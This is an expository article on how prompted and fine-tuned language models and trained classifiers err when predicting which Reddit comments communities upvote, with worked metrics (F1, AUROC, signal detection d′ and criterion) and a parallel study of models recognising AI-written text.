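# How prompted and fine-tuned language models err when they classify content that a community values

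## What is community-valued content, and how are a classifier's errors counted?

Community-valued content is what the members of an online community approve of, usually as shown by their votes, such as a sourced answer on a history forum or an in-joke on a gaming forum. Websites have long used software to find comments they should remove. Software that finds comments worth promoting is newer, and platforms want it for ordering feeds, rewarding contributors and helping moderators. An operator can prompt a large language model to do this by describing the task and asking for a verdict on each comment, or can fine-tune the model by training it further on comments that the community has already voted on. Models that are only prompted tend to reject most of what the community liked. Models fine-tuned on the votes accept more of it, but also more comments that the community did not like.

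Researchers are interested in good comments partly because removing bad ones has limits. On Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, volunteer moderators work through a queue of reported and removed posts. Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, point out that punishment does not teach people what to do instead. Moderators who want to encourage good posts have mostly had to read everything or find them by chance. The researchers therefore built the Positive Queue, a browser extension that marks posts with a high predicted score, and watched five moderators use it.

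Some evidence suggests that encouragement works. In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025) used 11 million Reddit posts to compare users who had received many upvotes or a paid award with similar users who had not. The rewarded users then posted 2% more often per day and had 2% fewer removals per day, and their later posts scored 57% higher. The last figure is hard to interpret because a high score was also one of the rewards. The fall in removals does not have that problem, though matching users after the fact gives weaker evidence than assigning rewards at random. Readers may benefit too. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) showed 460 American news readers comment sections in different orders. Under a political opinion piece, putting constructive or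 curious comments first made the section seem more informative and trustworthy than the newspaper's own order did. Under a restaurant article, most ratings did not change.

### Votes, picks and definitions

Votes are the easiest measure of value to collect and the closest to the definition above. A comment's score on Reddit is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) call a comment "high" if its score is above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and "low" if it is below the 70th. Using percentiles makes large and small communities comparable. They leave out comments between the two thresholds, which makes the classes easier to tell apart than in an ordinary thread.

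A comment's score reflects the approval of only those who saw it and voted. Timing and position affect who sees it, and existing votes attract more votes. In an experiment that Lambert and colleagues describe, posts with artificially boosted upvote counts ended up with more upvotes and replies. A comment that half the community loves and half hates ends up with a score near zero. One moderator in the Positive Queue study also complained that votes favour posts that a "silent lurking majority" can take in quickly over good posts that take longer to read.

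Editors' picks instead reflect a professional's view of what deserves attention. The New York Times gives a badge to comments that its moderators find especially interesting or thoughtful. Wang and Diakopoulos (2021), in *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, counted 326,901 of these picks among 13.2 million published comments, or 2.5%. Other outlets have similar schemes, and *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023) quotes criteria from their help pages, including "substantiated" and "respectful". *Making the Pick* finds that even within the New York Times, editors' criteria vary across news sections.

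Juarez Miro (2022), in *The comment gap*, compared samples of the New York Times's picks and its readers' picks and found that they coincided only 17.2% of the time. Readers rewarded confrontational and direct comments, while journalists rewarded conciliatory and articulate ones. Moderators are closer to their communities than newspaper editors are, but they can also disagree with the community's votes. Of the 13 posts that moderators in the Positive Queue study chose to reward, a model trained on their own subreddit's scores labeled four "undesirable" or "highly undesirable". Some of these disagreements are probably due to model errors, since the model misclassified more than a fifth of posts in testing.

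The remaining option is to write a definition and pay people to apply it. Saltz and colleagues define a constructive comment as one that makes specific or well-reasoned points that add to the reader's understanding, without disrespect or provocation. These labels measure how well a comment fits the definition, regardless of which community it came from. Definitions can also allow harsher comments than the word "constructive" suggests. The codebook in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) allows a single text to be both constructive and hateful. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) reviews research finding that constructive comments tend to contain more disagreement and less hedging than others.

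Raters who are given a definition don't agree all that well either. Wang and Diakopoulos gave crowd workers a description based on the New York Times's guidelines and collected five ratings for each of 200 comments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The workers rated the editors' picks 3.80 out of 5 on average and the other comments 3.10, so they tended to favor the same comments as the editors, but their ratings varied a lot.

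### What different communities reward

The largest attempt to infer a community's values from its votes is the study by Goyal and colleagues of 16,000 highly upvoted comments, 100 from each of 80 subreddits in 2016 and again in 2022. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to, and a description of the subreddit. The model had to name one to three qualities that might explain the upvotes, or answer "N/A" if the comment should have been downvoted. After merging similar qualities, the researchers had 64 categories for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

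Very few of these values were common to nearly all communities. Humour and being relatable appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years, and concision did so in 2016. Most values appeared in fewer than a quarter of them. In 2022, for instance, resilience appeared in seven subreddits and inclusivity in fourteen. Some differences follow written rules. The subreddits r/legaladvice and r/science restrict personal anecdotes, and their values didn't include "personal". Rules in r/depression and r/Showerthoughts restrict giving advice, and "guidance" was missing from their values. Values also change over time. By 2022, r/2007scape, a forum for the game Old School RuneScape, had lost "agreement" from its 2016 list and gained "critical perspective".

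Two annotators checked 160 comments and found that only 77% of the extracted values were present. GPT-4o also saw only popular comments, so the listed values may not be specific to them. Humour, for example, may be just as common in comments that nobody upvoted. The prompt told the model that every comment had received many upvotes, but 135 of its answers, marked "N/A", still said that the comment should have been downvoted, most often because of offensive language.

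The same study tested more directly whether "valued here" means "nice". Goyal and colleagues scored "high" and "low" comments from each subreddit for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and combined the three scores into one measure of prosocial behaviour. They then tested whether more prosocial comments were more likely to be in the "high" group. The relationship was strongly positive in 2016 in r/aww, a forum for cute pictures. But among the subreddits with a statistically significant relationship (about 59 of the 80 in 2016 and 50 in 2022), it was negative in 76.3% in 2016 and 82% in 2022, meaning that more prosocial comments were less likely to be in the "high" group.

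### Four kinds of classifier

A classifier here is any program that labels a comment "valued" or "not valued". Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of classifier on *VASTU*, a benchmark of 75,000 Reddit comments.

A feature-based model classifies a text using measured properties, such as its reading ease, its sentiment, the share of words that express emotion, or a numerical summary of its meaning. Logistic regression, the simplest example, learns a weight for each property from labelled comments and adds up the weighted properties. A fine-tuned encoder starts from a neural network such as BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Training on labelled comments then adjusts the network's weights so that those numbers predict the right class.

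The other two kinds are generative models, which produce their answer as text. A fine-tuned small language model, such as Gemma-3-4B or Qwen3-4B, has a few billion parameters. It learns the task from labelled comments through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A prompted model is usually much larger, like GPT-4o, and its weights do not change. It receives an instruction, perhaps a description of the community and a handful of examples, and then the comment. Any other information about the community's taste has to come from its general training.

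### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier judges 200 comments, 100 of which the community valued. The base rate, or the share of comments that are valued, is then 50%, so the test is balanced. The invented numbers below describe a cautious classifier.

| | Accepted as valued | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 valued comments | 20 | 80 |
| 100 non-valued comments | 8 | 92 |

The false-negative rate is the share of valued comments that the classifier rejects, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Recall is the share of valued comments that it accepts, 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-valued comments that it accepts, 8 out of 100, or 8%. Precision is the share of accepted comments that are valued. The classifier accepted 28 comments and 20 of them were valued, so precision is 20/28, or 71%.

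F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.71 × 0.20 / (0.71 + 0.20) ≈ 0.31

A classifier that labels everything "valued" has 100% recall, 50% precision, and an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. That is more than twice the score of the cautious classifier, which has at least some ability to tell valued content from the rest.

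If a classifier accepts comments at random with probability *p*, then on a balanced test its precision is 0.5 and its recall is *p*, which gives an F1 of *p*/(*p* + 0.5). F1 is 0.22 at *p* = 0.14, the rate at which the cautious classifier accepts comments. It is 0.50 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.67 at *p* = 1. None of these random classifiers can tell a valued comment from any other, yet F1 triples as the acceptance rate rises from 0.14 to 1. A low F1 on a balanced test may therefore mean only that the classifier accepts few comments, and a rise in F1 after someone rewrites a prompt may mean only that it accepts more. The 0.67 for accepting everything applies only to balanced tests. If only 5% of comments were valued, the same strategy would give an F1 of about 0.10.

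### Thresholds and AUROC

Many classifiers give each comment a score and accept the comment if its score exceeds a threshold. For example, three valued comments might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three non-valued ones 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier rejects one valued comment and accepts one non-valued comment, so the false-negative and false-positive rates are both 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false-positive rate to zero but increases the false-negative rate to 67%. Lowering it to 0.2 reduces the false-negative rate to zero but increases the false-positive rate to 67%. Changing the threshold changes the error rates without changing how well the scores separate valued comments from non-valued ones.

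AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier's scores separate valued from non-valued comments, without depending on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen valued comment has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-valued one, with ties counting half. The six comments make nine such pairs, and the valued comment has the higher score in six of them, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies yes-or-no judgements, makes the same distinction between how well a judge separates two classes (sensitivity) and how much evidence the judge demands before saying yes (the criterion).

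When a classifier returns only a yes or a no, as prompted models often do, most pairs are ties, and the AUROC reduces to the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate. For the cautious classifier above, that is (0.20 + 0.92)/2 = 0.56. The classifier that accepts everything gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which shows that it can't tell the two classes apart, as its F1 did not. But 0.56 describes the cautious classifier at a single threshold. If its yes or no came from a finer underlying score, the AUROC of that score could be higher.

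AUROC can also measure how well a lack of toxicity predicts what a community values. In the VASTU benchmark, Goyal and colleagues used a standard detector to rank comments from least to most toxic, then compared the ranking with the votes. The average AUROC over 15 communities was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so picking the less toxic of two comments as the valued one was, if anything, slightly worse than guessing.

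## How do the errors of prompted and fine-tuned models differ on the same comments?

The most direct comparison comes from the VASTU benchmark, in which Goyal and colleagues tested trained and prompted classifiers on the same Reddit comments to see whether they could predict which ones a community had valued. The trained classifiers did better, though none did very well. The researchers also report that the two groups made opposite mistakes. Models prompted with only a plain instruction rejected more than 80% of the valued comments, while trained encoders and feature-based models accepted most of them but also accepted more of the comments the community had not valued.

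### The comments and their labels

The VASTU benchmark has 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, which cover gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. All the comments date from 2016 and 2017, because data from those years were openly available. They probably come from a collection that Goyal and colleagues describe in their earlier study of Reddit's values. That collection contains every comment posted on 100 subreddits between 10 May 2016 and 4 February 2017. For the earlier study, they dropped comments by moderators and known bots, and comments that moderators or the people who wrote them had removed. If they did the same for VASTU, the test is missing the worst comments on each subreddit.

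VASTU uses the same cut-offs as the earlier study, labeling comments HIGH if their score is above the 95th percentile and LOW if it is below the 70th. The researchers chose these cut-offs after plotting comment scores from lowest to highest. In most subreddits the score barely changes up to the 70th percentile, and in almost all of them it starts rising sharply at the 95th.

A LOW label therefore mostly means a comment attracted few votes. Some of these comments annoyed people, but others may have arrived too late for many people to see. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* that replies posted early in a Reddit thread tend to get more upvotes and more answers than later ones. So some of VASTU's "false positives" may be good comments that too few people read, and no classifier could get a perfect score from the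 text alone.

In an ordinary subreddit, 5 comments in 100 would be HIGH and 70 would be LOW, so HIGH comments would make up about 7% of the total once the middle 25 are dropped. VASTU balances the classes, which raises that share to 50%. The researchers trained on 80% of the comments and tested on the other 20%, which came to 15,000 comments, or about 1,000 per subreddit.

### The classifiers

The feature-based models were logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Both used a numerical summary of the comment's meaning and more than 80 measured properties. These included politeness, toxicity, reading ease, and counts from LIWC, a standard dictionary that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion and certainty. Each added group of properties raised AUROC slightly, and LIWC gave the largest gain, 0.01.

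The encoders read the comment itself. The researchers combined the encoder's output with the same measured properties, and a final layer turned the combination into a prediction. It mattered a lot whether training could change the encoder's own weights. With those weights frozen, BERT reached an AUROC of 0.63, slightly below logistic regression at 0.65. With all its weights trained, it reached 0.70. (These three figures are for models trained on all 15 communities together.)

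The two small language models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, made one pass through a community's training comments and learned to answer HIGH or LOW without explanation. They did not receive the measured properties that the encoders received as input. This difference makes it harder to tell whether the encoders did better because of their design.

The prompted models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5-mini in 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Goyal and colleagues note that newer models might produce different results.

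The basic test prompt was zero-shot, meaning that it contained no labelled examples. It gave the model the subreddit's name and description and then the comment, without the post or comment being replied to. The model had to judge whether the comment would probably receive "high approval (top 5% of upvotes)" from the community, and answer HIGH or LOW.

### How well each classifier did

The table gives the main results. The first three classifiers had a separate version for each community, trained on that community's comments.

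| Classifier | Source of its knowledge | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT (encoder) | The community's votes | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | The community's votes | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B with LoRA | The community's votes | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | General training and the prompt | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | General training and the prompt | 0.56 | 0.38 |
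| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | General training and the prompt | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| DialogRPT (baseline) | Votes from across Reddit | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Inverted toxicity (baseline) | A toxicity detector | 0.45 | 0.41 |

GPT-5-mini did barely better than chance. Logistic regression, a far simpler method, beat all the language models, including the fine-tuned Gemma.

The AUROC comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models because they returned only HIGH or LOW, while the encoders gave each comment a probability.

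The F1 scores need more cautious interpretation. A classifier that accepts every comment gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test, and only ModernBERT beat that. Logistic regression fell just short, even though it separated the two classes clearly better than chance. GPT-5-mini's very low F1 is probably due more to how seldom it answered HIGH than to its slightly lower AUROC.

### What the two baselines add

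Goyal and colleagues included two existing tools that a platform might try before training a model. One was the toxicity detector Detoxify. Its AUROC was only 0.45, so a platform can't find valued comments by looking for inoffensive ones.

The other tool, DialogRPT, is a more demanding comparison because it learned from Reddit votes. Gao and colleagues built it from a version of GPT-2 that had already learned from 147 million Reddit conversations. They then trained it on pairs of replies from 2011 and 2012. Both replies in a pair answered the same comment and appeared within an hour of each other, which reduces the effect of timing, and one had clearly received more feedback. The model gives each reply a number, *h*, and training minimises

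−log [ e^(h₊) / (e^(h₊) + e^(h₋)) ]

where h₊ is the number for the reply with more feedback and h₋ is the number for the other. This quantity is close to zero when h₊ is much larger than h₋, and it grows when the model puts the two in the wrong order. Gao and colleagues trained separate versions to predict the number of direct replies, the length of the conversation that followed, and upvotes minus downvotes. The version for votes used 40.7 million pairs.

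DialogRPT, which was trained on votes for millions of pairs of comments from across Reddit, reached an AUROC of 0.59 on VASTU without further training, about the same as zero-shot GPT-4o. Votes from the whole site therefore carry some information about what a particular community likes. But logistic regression trained on only about 4,000 comments from each community reached 0.69, so a small amount of local data was more useful than a much larger amount from the whole site.

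That comparison probably makes DialogRPT look a little worse than it is. Its training data were about five years older than VASTU's comments. Gao and colleagues also designed it to compare replies to the same comment, but VASTU mixes comments from different threads, so differences in timing and audience affect the scores much more.

### False negatives and false positives

Goyal and colleagues plotted the false-positive rate against the false-negative rate for the best models in each family. The feature-based models and trained encoders missed relatively few valued comments but accepted a fair number of LOW ones. The zero-shot models had false-negative rates above 80%. The published AUROC and F1 values are more consistent with a rate that high for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-4o.

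The researchers say off-the-shelf language models act like "moderators" when the task needs "curators". They recommend trained, high-recall models for finding valued comments, and suggest that large language models might be better at explaining a ranking or doing a final check on it.

The set-up probably explains some of the difference. The classifiers were trained on data in which half of the comments were HIGH, whereas the prompt asked the language models to identify the top 5% and didn't mention that half of the test comments were HIGH. Given that prompt and no information about the community, a model could reasonably answer LOW almost every time, which would produce a false-negative rate near 100%. This doesn't explain the prompted models' low AUROC, because a model can rank comments well even if its estimate of the base rate is poor. But it makes the 80% figure weaker evidence about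 how the models understand the communities.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning a language model fixes the problem. Goyal and colleagues state that fine-tuning makes language models' errors more balanced. But Gemma's F1 after fine-tuning was 0.42, almost the same as zero-shot GPT-4o's 0.41. On a balanced test, a better-than-chance classifier with an F1 of 0.42 must reject more than 60% of the valued comments. If that F1 is right, Gemma was still very cautious, and only the encoders and feature-based models had high recall.

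Gemma's two scores are hard to reconcile. If it made no false positives, an F1 of 0.42 would mean a recall of about 27%, and the AUROC of its yes-or-no answers would be (0.27 + 1)/2, or about 0.63. False positives would lower that number, but the reported AUROC is higher, at 0.65. The researchers may have calculated AUROC from the model's internal probabilities, or averaging over communities may have distorted one of the scores.

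### Differences between topics

The first version of the study, from January 2026, reports AUROC by topic. It uses BERT as the encoder, and the GPT models are again zero-shot.

| Topic | BERT | Logistic regression | Gemma-3-4B with LoRA | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Politics | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Advice | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Questions and answers | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
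| Science | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Gaming | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Politics was the easiest topic for every classifier, although GPT-5-mini did equally well on advice and on questions and answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that valued political comments may share consistent patterns such as civility and good reasoning. They did not test this, and civility is a doubtful explanation because, in their own analysis of XGBoost, polite and supportive language slightly lowered the predicted value of political comments. Another possibility is that voters in political subreddits reward comments that take their side, and such comments may be easy to recognise from their words alone.

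Gaming was the hardest topic for the language models overall, though GPT-4o did marginally worse on science. Fine-tuning also helped least on gaming, where Gemma beat GPT-4o by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 on advice and 0.08 on politics. Gemma matched or slightly beat logistic regression on politics and advice but was 0.08 behind on gaming, so much of its overall deficit comes from gaming. BERT reached 0.69 on the gaming comments, so they did contain usable information.

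Small differences in this table, such as the gap between GPT-4o's scores on science and gaming, could easily be chance. If the 15 communities are spread evenly over the five topics, each topic has about 3,000 test comments, and sampling error alone would typically move an AUROC by about 0.01. The gap between BERT and GPT-4o is at least 0.11 in every topic, which is too large to be chance.

### How stable the results are

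The 95th percentile is a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for HIGH, so Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with others. The ranking of the models stayed the same, which is good evidence that the encoders' lead doesn't depend on one definition of a valued comment. But an operator can't use this result to predict error rates in a live thread, where valued comments are rare and many comments fall between the two classes.

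The ranking also stayed the same after a substantial revision of the study. In the January version, the best classifier was XLNet, an older encoder, with an AUROC of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.69. The later version replaced XLNet with ModernBERT and added tests in which the models saw some of the surrounding conversation. The best AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.62 for prompted models and from 0.65 to 0.71 for fine-tuned small language models. The best encoder was 0.12 ahead of the best prompted model in both versions. The January abstract emphasized the poor performance of reasoning models and gave no error rates, while the later abstract highlights the false-negative rate of more than 80%.

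Zero-shot GPT-4o has an AUROC of 0.58 in one table of the later version and 0.60 in another. This discrepancy is as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so a gap that small is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with ModernBERT, which leads by 0.14 or more.

The January version also reports Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Goyal and colleagues call the trained models reasonably calibrated, with scores between 0.22 and 0.24. But a classifier that gave every comment a 50% chance of being valued would score 0.25 on a balanced test, so the trained models' probabilities were only slightly more informative than that constant guess. An operator who wanted to accept only comments with a high chance of being valued, such as 90%, should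 first check the probabilities on local data.

The Brier score for inverted toxicity is stranger, at 0.81. Predicting with certainty that every comment is valued would give only 0.50 on a balanced test set. The baselines may have been tested on a different mix of HIGH and LOW comments than the other classifiers. If so, their F1 scores are not comparable with the rest of the table, but their AUROCs still are, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

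## Are prompted models reluctant to say yes, or unable to tell?

A model that rejects most valued comments may be unable to tell them from the rest, or it may tell them apart reasonably well but have such a high threshold for answering HIGH that it rarely does. An operator can fix this second problem, reluctance, by lowering the threshold, but that won't help a model that can't tell the comments apart. The scores that Goyal and colleagues published for VASTU allow a rough estimate of how much each problem contributes. They suggest that the prompted models missed valued comments mainly because of reluctance. But the models were also poor at telling the classes apart, so a lower threshold would let in many comments that the community did not value.

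### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of how strong the evidence is for "valued" and says yes if the strength exceeds a threshold. Valued comments give stronger evidence on average, but the two classes overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in each class follows a normal curve, and both curves have the same spread. Two numbers then describe the judge:

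d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is recall and FA is the false-positive (or "false alarm") rate. The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the peaks of the two curves, so a judge with a d′ of 0 can't tell the classes apart. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold. It is 0 for a neutral judge, positive for a conservative one and negative for a lenient one.

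All three of these invented judges reject 80% of the valued comments:

| Judge | d′ | c | Valued comments rejected | Non-valued comments accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Can't tell | 0 | 0.84 | 80% | 20% |
| Tells a little | 0.56 | 1.12 | 80% | 8% |
| Tells well, but is very conservative | 2.00 | 1.84 | 80% | 0.2% |

The false-negative rate alone therefore can't show whether a judge is reluctant or unable to tell. That takes the false-positive rate as well.

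### Does the 80% figure fit the published scores?

Goyal and colleagues do not list the error rates behind their figure of more than 80%, but the published F1 scores put a limit on what the rates can be. When half of the comments are valued,

F1 = 2H / (1 + H + FA)

For a given recall H, F1 is at most 2H/(1 + H), which it reaches when the classifier makes no false positives. A model that rejects more than 80% of the valued comments has a recall below 0.20, so its F1 must be below 0.33. This limit holds whatever the share of valued comments in the test, because F1 depends only on recall when there are no false positives.

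GPT-5-mini's zero-shot F1 of 0.20 fits the claim, but GPT-4o's 0.41 does not. An F1 of 0.41 requires a recall of at least 0.41/(2 − 0.41) = 0.26, so GPT-4o rejected at most 74% of the valued comments. The same calculation gives at most 77% for GPT-4o-mini, whose F1 was 0.38.

Averaging F1 over 15 communities doesn't explain the mismatch. The minimum recall rises faster and faster as F1 rises, so an average over uneven communities would imply a higher average recall, not a lower one. Averaging the F1 for HIGH with the F1 for LOW doesn't explain it either, because on a balanced test, a model that does at least as well as chance can't score below 0.33 on that measure, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.20.

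The figure of more than 80% therefore describes GPT-5-mini but probably not the other two models. A false-negative rate of up to 77% is still very high, but quoting the larger figure for prompted models in general is a mistake.

### Estimating the error rates

The published AUROC gives a second equation. The prompted models returned only HIGH or LOW, and the AUROC of a yes-or-no answer is (H + 1 − FA)/2. Writing A for the AUROC and combining the two equations gives

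H = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

FA = H − (2A − 1)

Goyal and colleagues published the AUROC and F1 scores in the table below. The other columns are estimates calculated from these formulas and do not appear in their paper.

| Zero-shot model | AUROC | F1 | Valued comments rejected | Non-valued comments accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.41 | 71% | 13% | 0.57 | 0.83 |
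| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.38 | 73% | 15% | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.20 | 88% | 6% | 0.39 | 1.38 |

By these estimates, GPT-4o labeled about 21% of the comments HIGH and GPT-5-mini about 9%, though the correct share was 50%.

All three models were reluctant to say yes and also poor at telling valued comments from others. Most of GPT-4o's false negatives come from its criterion. If it kept its sensitivity of 0.57 but used a neutral criterion, it would reject 39% of the valued comments instead of 71%. If it kept its criterion of 0.83 but had the sensitivity of ModernBERT, the best trained classifier, it would still reject 65%. ModernBERT's sensitivity is about 0.91, assuming its AUROC of 0.74 came from two normal curves of equal spread.

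The neutral version of GPT-4o would have an F1 of 0.61, close to logistic regression's 0.64. But it would label 39% of the non-valued comments as valued, up from 13%, and its accuracy would rise only from 58% to 61%.

GPT-5-mini's low F1 is also mainly due to its criterion. If it kept its own sensitivity but used GPT-4o's criterion, its F1 would rise from 0.20 to about 0.37, just below GPT-4o-mini's.

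### How far to trust the estimates

Because the published scores are rounded to two decimal places, GPT-4o's sensitivity (d′) could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.64 and its criterion (c) from 0.78 to 0.89. For GPT-5-mini, d′ could be from 0.30 to 0.51 and c from 1.31 to 1.47. GPT-5-mini is therefore clearly more conservative, but the evidence that it is less sensitive is weaker.

The two conflicting AUROCs for zero-shot GPT-4o, 0.58 and 0.60, matter more. If the correct value is 0.60 and the F1 is still 0.41, the false-negative rate barely changes, at 72%, but the false-positive rate falls to 8%. That would raise d′ to 0.83 and c to 1.00. This makes the estimate of how well GPT-4o could tell valued comments from others unreliable, though the estimate of how often it missed them is fairly solid.

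The formulas also fail for the fine-tuned small language models. They give impossible false-positive rates of about −5% for Gemma-3-4B and −1% for Qwen3-4B, and rounding could explain only Qwen's result. Goyal and colleagues probably calculated these models' AUROC from the probabilities of the two answers.

If the researchers used probabilities for the prompted models too, the estimates in the table are wrong, but the limits based on F1 alone still hold. A count of each model's HIGH and LOW answers for each class would settle the question.

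### How much ranking ability a yes-or-no answer hides

A conservative model answers LOW so often that most pairs of comments are tied, even when it came much closer to accepting one than the other. The AUROC of its answers can therefore be well below that of its underlying preference.

If the evidence follows two normal curves with equal spread, the AUROC of the underlying preference is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.66 instead of 0.58 for GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini is more reluctant to answer HIGH, so ties lower its AUROC more, and the formula gives 0.61 instead of 0.53. GPT-5-mini may therefore have seemed barely better than chance more because it seldom answered HIGH than because it couldn't tell the classes apart.

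The same assumption also narrows the gap between GPT-4o and ModernBERT, a trained model. The published gap of 0.16 compares ModernBERT's score from graded probabilities, 0.74, with GPT-4o's score from yes-or-no answers. If ModernBERT also had to answer yes or no at a neutral threshold, it would score only about 0.68, and the gap would be 0.10. If both models gave graded answers, the gap would be 0.08.

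These corrections assume equal spread, and there is some evidence against it. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small open models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Llama-3-8B with and without instruction tuning) on factual questions over 168,000 trials. The "signal" was a correct answer, the "noise" was an incorrect one, and the "evidence" was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer.

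A plot of z(H) against z(FA) at many thresholds has a slope of 1 if the evidence for the two classes is equally spread out. At the ordinary temperature setting, Cacioli found slopes between 0.54 and 0.84, so the evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The instruction-tuned models had the lowest slopes.

With a slope of *s*, the AUROC of GPT-4o's underlying preference becomes

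AUROC = Φ( [z(H) − *s* × z(FA)] / √(1 + *s*²) )

A slope of 0.8 gives 0.61, and a slope of 0.6 gives 0.54, which is below the published score. If the evidence varied more for the non-valued comments instead, a slope of 1.25 would give 0.70. Nobody has measured the slope for judgements of Reddit comments, and Cacioli's task was very different because the models were in effect grading their own answers. We therefore can't tell from a single pair of error rates whether GPT-4o ranks comments better or worse than the fine-tuned Gemma, which scores 0.65. None of these estimates reaches ModernBERT's 0.74, though if the yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of 0.60, the equal-spread estimate would rise to 0.72.

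### A parallel case: recognising AI-written text

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by recording how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread* for a different judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The correct answer to that question is known for every text, whereas votes depend partly on who happened to see a comment.

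A pilot study used short German chat messages, some written by students and some by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four commercial models judged whether each message was written by AI, using five versions of the prompt, and rated their confidence. With every prompt, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Of the two models that had written the messages, one recognised at most 7% of its own and the other at most 14%.

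On those answers alone, all four models look equally hopeless. Their confidence ratings show large differences:

| Model | AUROC of the confidence ratings, across prompts |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69–0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63–0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53–0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20–0.34 |

With its best prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the messages very well but still called nearly all of them human, so its problem was reluctance to call a message AI. GPT-5.4-mini instead put the messages in the wrong order, rating human messages as more like AI than the AI messages. A threshold applies equally to every text, so it can't cause that error, and changing it can't fix it.

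VASTU's published averages show no such reversal. Even GPT-5-mini's lowest score for a topic was 0.51. But the pilot shows that modern commercial models can answer yes very rarely and still have a useful underlying ranking. The arithmetic above suggests the same for GPT-4o, to a much smaller degree.

### What the models represent and what they answer

Laubrock's main study looked inside six open models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. It compared each "base" model, which had only learned to continue text, with a version that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. There were three sets of German texts:

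- 300 chat messages, each cut to 25 words
- 103 segments of newspaper articles
- 238 textbook summaries

Each model was given a text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock used the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human) instead of a written answer. Ranking the texts by this difference gives an AUROC that does not depend on the threshold and converts to d′ as √2 × z(AUROC). Laubrock calculated the criterion from how often the difference was above zero.

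Laubrock also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict the right answer from a model's internal activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. Two thirds of the way through the network, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. When the labels were shuffled, the probes performed at chance.

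The models' own answers were much worse. Many had a d′ near zero, and some were clearly negative, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3-8B on the newspaper segments. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A researcher who saw only the answers would have found an extreme criterion and could have missed that the underlying order was reversed.

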